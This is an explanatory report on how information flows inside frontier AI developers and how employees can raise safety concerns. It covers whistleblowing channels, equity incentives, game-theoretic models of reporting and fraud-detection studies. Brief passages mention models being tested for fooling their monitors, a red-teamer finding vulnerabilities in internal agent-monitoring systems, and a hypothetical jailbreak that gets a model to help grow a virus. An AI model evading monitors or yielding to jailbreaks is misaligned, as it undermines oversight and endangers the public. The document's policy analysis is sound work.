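# Internal information sharing and whistleblowing at AI developers

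## What employees of an AI developer can see, and where they can take a concern

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and build products on them. Frontier developers are those with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a developer releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and argue about whether it is ready. Almost all of this happens in private, where only insiders see it. Insiders are employees, contractors and former staff whose work has given them non-public knowledge of the company. Whistleblowing is when an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. The report can be internal, to someone within the company, or external, to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public.

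According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, legislators and the press first took a serious interest in whistleblowing at AI developers in 2024, over the exit agreements that OpenAI had required of departing staff. Besides the legal questions, there is a practical question of whether problems would come to light earlier if more employees could see safety and financial information.

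### What there is to know

The most familiar safety information comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help a user grow a dangerous virus. Developers also keep incident logs, which record cases where a model or a user did something harmful or unexpected, and their security teams know of weaknesses that an intruder could use to steal a model. Some important facts may never be written down. For example, only the few people involved may know that a team had ten days for a test that needed thirty, or that an executive approved a model for use before the results were in.

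*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions it says developers should answer about the models their own staff use. They include how long a model works without a human steering it (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it. Insiders may know the answers to these questions, but most outsiders don't. The paper also gives an example of a visitor finding problems from the inside. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

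The financial information includes revenue, how fast the company spends its cash, its promises to investors, the computing it has committed to buy from cloud providers, and the terms of employees' shares. Staff who hold shares have a private interest in this information. It may also bear on safety, since a company running short of money has a reason to launch early.

At OpenAI, financial figures seem to be harder for employees to see than most other information. An engineer who left in mid-2025 after about a year wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company ran on the messaging service Slack, with a handful of workspaces under different permissions, and that revenue and burn numbers were "more closely guarded". This is one person's impression. Some figures still leak. In April 2026, people not authorized to speak told Semafor that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year,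 while other projections seen by investors put the number above $30 billion. An employee who relied on the press could not have known which was right.

### Why outsiders see so little

Outsiders can learn about a publicly available model from user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and rivals' studies. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only within the company produces no such signals, so regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do. Internal models can also be riskier than public ones, because developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs.

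Months can pass between internal use and release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study. More recently, OpenAI staff apparently used GPT-5.5 before the public could, and Anthropic staff apparently did the same with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to the updated text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers could have strong strategic and economic reasons never to release their most advanced systems. Of the 20 researchers in the interview study who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Twenty opinions are weak evidence of what companies will do, and participants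 also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need to earn money from them and leaks by insiders.

Outsiders can learn some of what happens inside AI developers. Developers publish safety reports, and Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found serious weaknesses. California now requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the companies write these summaries themselves, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for checking them independently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection as one way to address it.

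### Circles of access

Insiders also differ in what they can see. The smallest group is the team that ran a test or found a fault. Its members know the raw results and how carefully they were obtained.

In the February 2026 version of its safety framework (a developer's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards), the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to share its Risk Reports, unredacted, with "regular-clearance staff". These reports set out how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it has gone ahead with them. Anthropic may cut trade secrets, private data and details that could help someone cause harm from the public version. It intends staff access as a check on these cuts, since a large number of employees will have read the full text and can object if the public version leaves out too much. Whether any employee has done so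 is a separate question. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

An AI developer may tell all its staff about an incident without telling the public. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum, and the company told its employees but not the public, as GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* recounts from New York Times reporting. *Reflections on OpenAI*, however, describes how the engineer who wrote it regularly read news about the company in the press before anyone had announced it internally.

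Under need-to-know access, people see only the information their own task requires, whatever their rank. The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, described a practice at OpenAI called "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance for it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the story to several unnamed people close to the company. Anthropic had a similar, non-binding plan in October 2024 for several clearance levels and role-based permissions, covering its training techniques among other things. The plan is still on the page where the company tracks changes to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026).

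The executives who make decisions and the board that oversees them do not necessarily know more about a given model than its testers. Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the framework) make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. They normally decide before sending the report, with internal reviewers' criticisms, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors. But the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create.

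### From a problem to its correction

A company corrects a problem only if someone has access to the information, notices that something is wrong, says so, and is heard by a person with authority, and the company then acts.

In a hypothetical case, nine days before a launch, a tester asks a new model forty questions about growing a dangerous virus, using a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model past its refusals. The model gives useful answers to fourteen of them, while the company's safety framework allows only two.

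The result may be visible only to employees who wouldn't understand it. For example, the tester might be a software engineer, and the only virologist on staff might not have clearance for the project.

Even with clearance, the virologist may miss the fourteen answers because the dashboard shows only that the model passes 96 per cent of all safety tests. The tester may think the result is a bug in the test, and she may well be right.

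Suppose she understands what the numbers mean but says nothing, because the launch date is public, her colleagues have worked weekends to meet it, and a large block of her shares vests in March. She may also assume that someone more senior has seen the same numbers.

If she does tell her manager, he may tell his superiors that there was "some noise in the biology tests". If she writes to the compliance office, a lawyer may need a week to find a colleague who can explain the result and another few days to reach the people who decide, and by then the model has been released.

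The executives may also read her report, understand it and launch anyway. This can be justified, for example if they know of a separate filter that blocks such answers before they reach a user, and then they should tell her about it. It is a failure if they have no such reason and only hope to repair the model later.

A problem is corrected only if a suitable person has access, notices the problem, speaks up and is heard, and someone then acts. If p₁ is the chance of access and p₂ to p₅ are the chances of the later steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of correction is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. With a four in five chance at every step, that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Perfect access alone would raise it to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. These inputs are made up, and in a real company the steps affect one another. A tester who expects to be ignored has less reason to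 speak, and colleagues who can see the same result can back her up. Still, wider access has a limited effect where managers soften bad news.

### Routes for a concern

Most concerns start as conversation, and developers prefer it that way. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends ordinary business channels for most safety concerns, saying that judging them takes a lot of context. Companies and authorities also set up specific routes for raising concerns, called reporting channels. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its safety framework. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act.

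| Route | Who receives the concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | Colleagues, a project meeting, a launch review | Anthropic's forum for safety suggestions |
| Line management | The manager, then the manager's superiors | OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly |
| Specialist office | Compliance, legal, human resources or security staff | OpenAI's compliance team, which consults subject experts |
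| Anonymous line | Often the compliance office, without the sender's name | OpenAI's Integrity Line |
| Safety officer or committee | People with a formal role in safety decisions | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Board | Directors, or a committee of them | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Public authority | A regulator, law enforcement or a legislature | The US Securities and Exchange Commission; the California Attorney General's hotline |
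| Press or public | A journalist, or anyone who reads an open letter | The 2024 letter by OpenAI staff and former staff calling for a "right to warn" |

An insider does not have to use these channels in order. OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to a public authority without informing the company first, but it lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct.

Employees can report a crime to a public authority, but much of what worries staff at an AI developer breaks no law. LawAI gives an example similar to the invented one above, in which internal tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Unless the release violates some law or regulation, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who tells the government. Since LawAI wrote this, California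 has passed a statute on frontier AI that covers some such dangers. Federal law has a similar limit for trade secrets. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### The terms of employment

An insider deciding whether to speak out has usually signed several contracts. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids disclosing the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI observes that it can still be a powerful deterrent because the employee cannot be sure beforehand what a court will do.

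Pay also matters, because many developers pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units that vest, or become the employee's, over time. Employees must stay at the company to earn their unvested equity. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because no stock exchange trades them. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their shares.

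Most American employees work at will, meaning either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason, as long as the reason is lawful. Retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, isolation or another penalty for raising a concern, can be hard to prove. If the company in the example dismisses its tester in February, she loses the shares that were due in March, and the company does not have to explain the timing.

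## What theory predicts about wider access, silence and reward

If five people can see the tester's fourteen dangerous answers, showing them to another forty-five gives the company more chances of hearing about the problem, but it also gives everyone a better excuse for leaving the reporting to someone else. Theory can show what determines which effect is larger, but it cannot settle which is larger at a real AI developer.

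### More eyes and more leaks

This model is illustrative, and its inputs are invented. Suppose n people have access to test results that contain a serious problem. Each person notices the problem with probability p and, if they notice it, reports it with probability q, so each person reports it with probability pq. If they act independently, the chance that nobody reports is (1 − pq)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

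With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the chance is about 27 per cent for five people and 95 per cent for fifty. But if q falls to 0.02 in the larger group because everyone expects a colleague to speak, the chance is about 18 per cent, lower than for five. Fifty people still do better than five as long as q stays above roughly 0.03, a tenth of its original value.

Each person with access might also leak the information, on purpose or through a stolen laptop. If that risk is 0.1 per cent per person, the total risk grows with the number of people as follows.

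| People with access | Chance of a report (q = 0.3) | Chance of a report (q = 0.02) | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 71% | 8% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 95% | 18% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 33% | 9.5% |

If q stays at 0.3, widening access from five people to fifty adds 69 percentage points to the chance of a report and about 4 to the chance of a leak. The next fifty people add about 4 points to the chance of a report and nearly 5 to the chance of a leak. Early additions bring most of the benefit, while the leak risk keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of people.

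Whether it is better to show results to fifty people than to five also depends on how much harm a leak would do. If the results certainly contain a problem, five is better only if a leak would do more than about sixteen times as much harm as an unreported problem. But people can also leak results that contain no problem, so if only one set of results in ten has a serious problem, a leak would need to do only about 1.6 times as much harm. A developer could therefore have good reason to show fifty people the finding that a model helps with growing a virus, but show only five the exact wording of the jailbreak.

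The weakest part of this model is the assumption that people notice things independently. Colleagues often have the same training and look at the same dashboard, so they may miss the same problems. Suppose that half of all problems are invisible to every engineer on a team, and that each engineer notices the other half with probability 0.4. The average chance of noticing a problem is still 0.2, but now five engineers produce a report 24 per cent of the time and fifty only 50 per cent, which is the most that any number of engineers can reach. Adding to the original five a single virologist, who notices either kind of problem with probability 0.8 and is as likely as the engineers to report what they notice, raises the chance to 42 per cent. That is a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 26 from adding forty-five engineers, and it carries a fraction of the leak risk.

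### Waiting for someone else

Game theory has a standard explanation for the fall in q. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's sacrifice is enough to benefit a whole group. Each of n players decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, every player receives a benefit b; otherwise, they all receive nothing. Each volunteer also loses c, which is smaller than b.

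A player should act if they are sure that nobody else will, and stay quiet if they are sure that someone else will, because acting carries a personal loss. The group does well if it has agreed in advance who will volunteer. If the players are identical and have no such agreement, the natural solution is a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone volunteers with the same probability and nobody can gain by changing their own.

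Let x be the chance that a given player stays quiet. Volunteering yields b − c. Staying quiet yields b unless all the other n − 1 players stay quiet, so it is worth b(1 − xⁿ⁻¹) on average. Players will randomise only if the two options are equally good, so xⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all n players stay quiet is xⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost of acting is half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 25 per cent for two players, 42 per cent for five and 46 per cent for ten, and it approaches 50 per cent as the group grows. Most of the increase comes from the first few people added, since a player who is alone always acts. Each player's chance of acting falls much faster, from 16 per cent in a group of five to 1.4 per cent in a group of fifty, so the drop to 0.02 in the first model is plausible.

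In Diekmann's game, everyone already knows about the problem. Suppose instead that each person notices it with probability 0.2, as before, and that the cost of reporting is still half the benefit. In a group of up to four, anyone who notices should report, because the chance that no one else will is above one half. The chance of a report peaks at 59 per cent with four people and falls gradually to 51 per cent with fifty. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009), a paper in theoretical biology, also finds that a group is most likely to act at an intermediate size.

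These predictions assume that people care only about the result and their own costs. Some people, however, would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, call them "let-me-do-it" types. Between 15 and 36 per cent of subjects in their laboratory experiment behaved this way, depending on the cost and on whether donors got public recognition. Suppose 15 per cent of staff report whatever they notice, everyone else stays silent, and each person has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a problem (p = 0.2). The chance of at least one report is then 78 per cent with fifty people and 14 per cent with five. The share of such people at an AI developer could be much lower, because the good deed in the experiment cost only one to four dollars.

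The most direct remedy the game suggests is to make one named person responsible for each test result, so that she cannot assume a colleague will report a problem. But she may miss the problem, and with p = 0.2 she usually will. A company can reduce this risk by letting many people see the result and making one of them responsible for collecting doubts and passing them on. That person's bonus should not depend on the launch date.

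Letting people talk to each other also helps. Diekmann concluded that players have a clearly rational strategy only when they can communicate freely. Colleagues who can discuss a result can agree on who will report it, and a shared list of open concerns would show them whether anyone has reported it. Need-to-know rules may prevent two people who have each seen half of the problem from discussing it.

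Lower costs help even when people cannot coordinate. In a group of ten, cutting the cost of reporting from half of the benefit to a tenth reduces the chance that everyone stays silent from 46 to 8 per cent. Joint reports may lower the cost for each signatory, since a company will find it harder to punish twelve people than one. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a case where the cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. A larger group can then be more likely to act than a smaller one, if the initial cost is low enough.

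### One employee's decision

For an employee of an AI developer, c is mostly a matter of her job and her shares. A simple way to set out her decision is to say that she reports if

fM + m + wR > rL

Here f is the amount by which her report raises the chance of a fix, and M is how much money she would give up for a fix. The moral motive m is the value she puts on having spoken, whatever the outcome. R is a reward and w is the chance of receiving it. The chance of retaliation is r, and L is the pay and equity she would lose if it happened.

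Suppose retaliation would cost the tester $900,000 in unvested shares and $100,000 in pay while she looks for another job, and she puts the chance of it at 20 per cent. Her expected loss from reporting is $200,000. She thinks a report would raise the chance of a fix by 30 percentage points. A fix is worth $400,000 to her, and speaking up is worth another $30,000 whatever the outcome. An internal report earns no reward, so her expected benefit is $150,000. She stays silent, although she cares a great deal about the problem.

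Fairly small changes would reverse this. If she thought the report would raise the chance of a fix by 50 percentage points, the left side would be $230,000 and she would speak. She would also speak if the risk of retaliation were 10 per cent, or if her contract let her keep two thirds of her unvested shares after a dismissal. A company that wants to hear from her can therefore start, without giving up any equity, by showing staff that earlier reports led to action.

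Wider access affects several of these terms. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will get the same fix without her, her own report adds only 12 points to the chance of a fix instead of 30, and the value of the fix in her calculation drops from $120,000 to $48,000. Her moral motive does not shrink in this way, because a colleague's report does not count as hers. Wider access also makes an anonymous report safer, because more people could have sent it. A manager who guesses the sender has a one in five chance of being right if five people had access and a one in fifty chance if fifty did, unless the wording or timing gives her away.

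Shares an employee already owns can deter her from reporting a problem or encourage her to report it. If fixing the problem delays the launch and takes 5 per cent off vested shares worth $2 million, she loses $100,000 even if nobody retaliates, and a law against retaliation would not compensate her. But if she expects a release to end in a scandal that halves the share price, the same shares give her a reason to speak early.

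Nobody does these sums so precisely, and to a person with a mortgage, losing $1 million may feel far more than five times as bad as losing $200,000. The formula also leaves out loyalty, exhaustion and the wish to stay friends with one's team. It is still useful for comparing policies, because each policy has to work by changing one of the formula's terms.

### What a reward can do

Some governments pay people whose information leads to a fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. Suppose the tester could report to an agency with similar rules, and a successful case would bring a $10 million fine, of which she would receive 20 per cent, or $2 million. A 5 per cent chance of that reward adds $100,000 to the left side, bringing it to $250,000. That would be enough if the risk of retaliation stayed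 at 20 per cent. If going outside doubles the risk to 40 per cent, her expected loss is $400,000 and she still says nothing. She would need a reward of more than $5 million at the same odds, or an agency that handled reports well enough to give her a 15 per cent chance of the $2 million.

Economists usually study whistleblower rewards as a way to deter companies from breaking the law. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) looks for the lowest reward that would do this. He finds that it depends on what the company gains from the violation compared with the penalty, what the whistleblower loses by reporting, and how likely a report is to succeed.

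Suppose a company gains $10 million by breaking a rule. If the fine is $40 million, a 25 per cent chance of having to pay it removes the expected profit. If the fine is $20 million, the chance has to be 50 per cent, so the reward has to be higher to get more people to come forward. Givati concludes, oddly, that lesser violations may call for larger rewards, because the law often punishes them more lightly.

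*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) gives an example that fits AI developers well: young employees of a start-up may need a higher reward than older employees about to retire from a car manufacturer, because they have more future employment to lose. However, the paper also finds that the best reward does not always rise with how much the whistleblower stands to lose, so the most exposed employees should not necessarily get the most.

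Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, are more cautious about penalties. They compared several psychological theories of why employees report and found that the best policy depends on which theory is true. In general, it involves neither setting the highest possible penalties nor routinely pursuing every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. This might apply to the tester, who wants a delayed launch and a better filter. If her report could bring a fine that ruins the company and puts her friends out of work, she may keep quiet, while a colleague with a grudge might welcome the same fine.

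Money could also displace the moral motive, so that m falls as R rises. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found little sign of this in a laboratory experiment, although other experiments conflict.

### False reports

Rewards also give people a reason to invent or exaggerate concerns. Even without rewards, wider access produces more mistaken alarms, and someone has to look into each one. If each person with access independently has a 1 per cent chance of raising a mistaken alarm, the chance of at least one is 5 per cent with five people and 39 per cent with fifty.

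The economic objection to rewards is that false reports sometimes succeed, which weakens deterrence. Suppose a company that breaks the rule has a 30 per cent chance of paying a $40 million fine, and a company that obeys it has a 10 per cent chance of paying the same fine because of a false report. Breaking the rule then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, or $8 million in expected fines, which is less than the $10 million the company gains by breaking it. Givati argues that a higher reward can restore deterrence because it draws out more true reports than false ones. In his 2016 paper, this relationship has limits, and rewards are better than employing more investigators when the risk of a false report is small.

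*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* also covers penalties for false reports. In the paper's model, where retaliation is likely to be severe, larger rewards should be combined with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, and courts must be able to tell honest reports from fraudulent ones. Rewards do not work where courts are imprecise or institutions are weak. This is a serious difficulty for AI, since even specialists may disagree about whether fourteen answers out of forty show a dangerous model or a badly designed test. Penalties would have to be limited to deliberate lies, or they would deter a tester who is honest but unsure.

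Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that the number of false tips matters little for compliance as long as few succeed. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. This is a fair answer to the worry about deterrence, but an agency still needs enough experts to find the few good reports quickly, and experts on dangerous AI capabilities are scarce.

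### Going around the company

Companies often object that rewards teach employees to take evidence to the government instead of reporting it internally. Some rules do encourage employees to go to the government quickly. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm note, a US Justice Department programme announced in 2024 pays only for misconduct the government does not yet know about. The same programme favours companies that report themselves within 120 days of an internal complaint, so they have a reason to take such complaints seriously.

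Iwasaki's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* presents a model in which the objection that external rewards discourage internal reporting is right only for large rewards. An employee who sees a crime under way can tell an honest, independent compliance department at once, or collect stronger evidence for an agency while the harm grows. If the reward is very small, the company knows that she will never go to the agency, so it ignores her internal report and she has little reason to make one. A moderate reward makes her threat to go to the agency credible, which gives the company a reason to stop when she reports internally and gives her a reason to report. If the reward is very large, she would lose too much by letting the company stop in time, so she waits.

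With the tester's numbers, a fix is worth $400,000 to her. If an internal report would lead to the fix and she could otherwise expect $100,000 from a reward, she should tell the company. If she could expect $1 million from a reward, she would do better to wait, considering money alone.

Iwasaki also cites figures on what whistleblowers do. Of 107 employees who sued on the government's behalf under a law that gives them a share of the proceeds, 96 had first raised the matter internally. Among current and former employees who received SEC awards, about 83 per cent had raised their concerns internally or understood that their supervisor or compliance department knew of the possible violations. A reward therefore does not make everyone bypass the company. But these figures cover only people who sued or won awards, and there is no comparison group without rewards, so they cannot show whether rewards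 reduced internal reporting. The assumption of an honest and independent compliance department is also too favourable to some companies.

Depoorter and De Mot point out in *Whistle Blowing* (2004) that rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the money recovered may prolong fraud, because waiting lets the recovery grow. Competition between whistleblowers only partly solves this, because the stigma of whistleblowing discourages them from racing to report. A percentage has an even more basic defect for AI safety, since there may be no fine to share if a tester stops a dangerous release in time. A scheme meant to prevent harm would need some other basis for payment, such as a fixed sum for information that an agency confirms.

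### Rewards for AI whistleblowers

Little of this theory deals with AI directly. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own. They apply Givati's reasoning to AI and favour high rewards, because a company or state could gain enormously from breaking a rule that slows it down, and because the whistleblower may give up a very lucrative career in a small industry where people know one another. They suggest paying a larger share of the fine than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference. The reward should stay below the fine, since otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit.

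The argument for a generous reward is reasonable where a company has broken a clear rule. It is weaker for the many safety concerns that involve no violation, because then there is no fine to share. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says that an agency with the power to act is as important as the protections. In the tester's formula, both f and w are close to zero if the agency lacks that power.

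Employers may also adapt to rewards. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) examines whether companies will choose some employees because they are unlikely to report, at the expense of productivity. An AI developer could respond more easily by letting fewer people see the results. In the first model, if access shrinks from fifty people to five, the chance of a report is at most 67 per cent, even if the reward is large enough that everyone who notices the problem reports it.

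## Company records: who detects wrongdoing, and what share ownership does to reporting

The last section used invented probabilities of noticing and reporting a problem. Better figures exist for fraud at ordinary companies, because exposed frauds lead to lawsuits, fines and share price changes that researchers can study. They can work out who exposed a fraud and how much stock the company's employees held. They can learn much less about problems that an employee stopped early, since those rarely reach a court.

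### Who exposed large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits brought between 1996 and 2004, and narrowed them to 216 by dropping foreign and smaller companies, dismissed cases, settlements of less than $3 million and a few other groups. They then searched the press, finding about 800 articles per case, to find out who first exposed each alleged fraud. The companies almost always settled without admitting anything, so some of these cases may not have been frauds.

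In about 30 per cent of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the remaining 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed 10.5 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent, although finding fraud is much closer to their job.

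The authors think access to information explains part of this. Employees learn about a fraud in the course of their normal work, while a lawyer or a securities regulator has to go looking for it. To test this, they listed ten kinds of people who might have exposed each fraud and estimated what made one kind more likely to do so than another. They counted only employees and auditors as having inside access, because most whistleblowers in those two groups had relied on inside information. Inside access raised the chance of exposing a given fraud by 15 percentage points. But when the authors gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that outsiders will do the work of investigating when the stakes are high enough.

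This result compares insiders with outsiders. A developer deciding whether five or fifty employees should see a test result needs a comparison among insiders, and the paper has only one, included as a check on something else. Employees exposed fewer frauds in industries where companies have more layers of management. Staff in flatter companies may see more of what executives do, and may also be less afraid of them. The measure of management layers describes whole industries, so it can't separate these two explanations.

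Employees' ratings of their employers offer another hint. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that overall ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years when a company was committing misconduct. The fall came mostly from older employees and those working in the company's headquarters state. Perhaps people near the top sensed that something was wrong. Ratings may also have fallen because managers who falsify accounts are unpleasant to work for. In any case, giving a bad rating is very different from reporting misconduct.

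Open-book management means showing ordinary staff the company's accounts and teaching them to read them. A direct test would compare misconduct at companies that do this with misconduct at similar companies where only a few executives see the accounts. Neither of these studies makes that comparison.

The 17 per cent figure probably understates what employees contributed. If a newspaper broke a story without crediting a source, Dyck and colleagues credited the newspaper, though they admit an employee may have secretly tipped it off. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they name the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal as the whistleblower, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Their sample also leaves out all frauds that stayed hidden or that someone inside stopped before the public heard of them. The frauds stopped early matter most for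 judging whether wider access makes problems surface sooner.

Financial rewards also appear to encourage employees to report fraud. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds in the sample and 14 per cent of those in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for regulation and layers of management. Weak lawsuits were, if anything, rarer in health care, so the rewards didn't seem to produce many false claims. However, the whole sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers.

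These numbers are also shares of a total, so changes over time are hard to interpret. After Congress tightened the rules on corporate accounting and whistleblower protection in 2002, the employees' share fell from 18 to 13 per cent, while the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The employees' share could have fallen because auditors became more active, even if just as many employees reported wrongdoing.

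### Tips and hotlines

Most workplace fraud is much smaller. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated. The latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from January 2024 to September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, so they brought at least 24 per cent of all the cases to light. Another 14 per cent of the tips were anonymous, and some of those may also have come from employees.

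Nine in ten of these cases involved an employee stealing or misusing the employer's property, and the median loss was $104,000. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements, and those lasted a median of 24 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases. An employee who pads expenses may be easier to catch than a finance department that invents revenue, so the share of cases detected through tips could be quite different for accounting frauds.

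ACFE also found that organisations with a formal reporting channel lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Organisations that set up a hotline probably also have better auditors and stricter payment rules, which would account for some of the difference. Many whistleblowers didn't use a formal channel. Those who told someone in the organisation directly most often went to their own supervisor (32 per cent), who at an AI developer would often be the person whose launch the report could put at risk.

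The survey's main weakness is that members chose which cases to describe and could describe only frauds that somebody had found and investigated.

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) covers nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and web reporting systems. Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active if more employees used it, if their reports contained more information and if management followed up more often. Companies with more active systems faced fewer lawsuits. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, adds that companies with more reports also received fewer and smaller government fines.

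The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and how willing its staff are to report them. A company with 100 problems whose staff report 60 per cent of them receives 60 reports, and so does a company with 300 problems whose staff report 20 per cent. If willingness varies more between companies than wrongdoing does, the companies with the most reports will often be the healthier ones.

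An AI developer therefore shouldn't treat a rise in safety concerns as bad news in itself. It is less clear whether the developer would benefit from persuading staff to file more reports. Competent, honest managers may both earn the trust that leads employees to report and keep the company out of court, in which case the reports are more a sign of good management than a cause of fewer lawsuits. Much of the benefit may also come from following up on reports, which buying reporting software doesn't ensure.

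### Do stock options keep employees quiet?

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price set in advance, so it becomes valuable only if the share rises above that price. Companies usually falsify their accounts to make the business look better and hold the share price up. An employee with many options therefore stands to lose money when the fraud is exposed.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs that this keeps ordinary staff silent. They collected 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with all those in an executive pay database that had no alleged violation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). Posner (2016), in a legal blog post on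 the study, gives the average size of ordinary employees' option grants.

| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |

The paper's explanation is that managers were using the grants to buy silence, since grants rose when there was something to hide and fell afterward.

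Growth could produce the same pattern. A company that is hiring quickly has more people to give options to, and one that is short of cash may pay in options instead of higher salaries. Both kinds of company may be tempted to exaggerate their results. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, a working paper that combines US Census data with SEC enforcement records, found that employment at fraudulent companies grew during the fraud and that far more staff left afterwards. Total grants would then rise and fall with the workforce, even if each employee received the same number of options and whistleblowing played no part in the decision to grant them.

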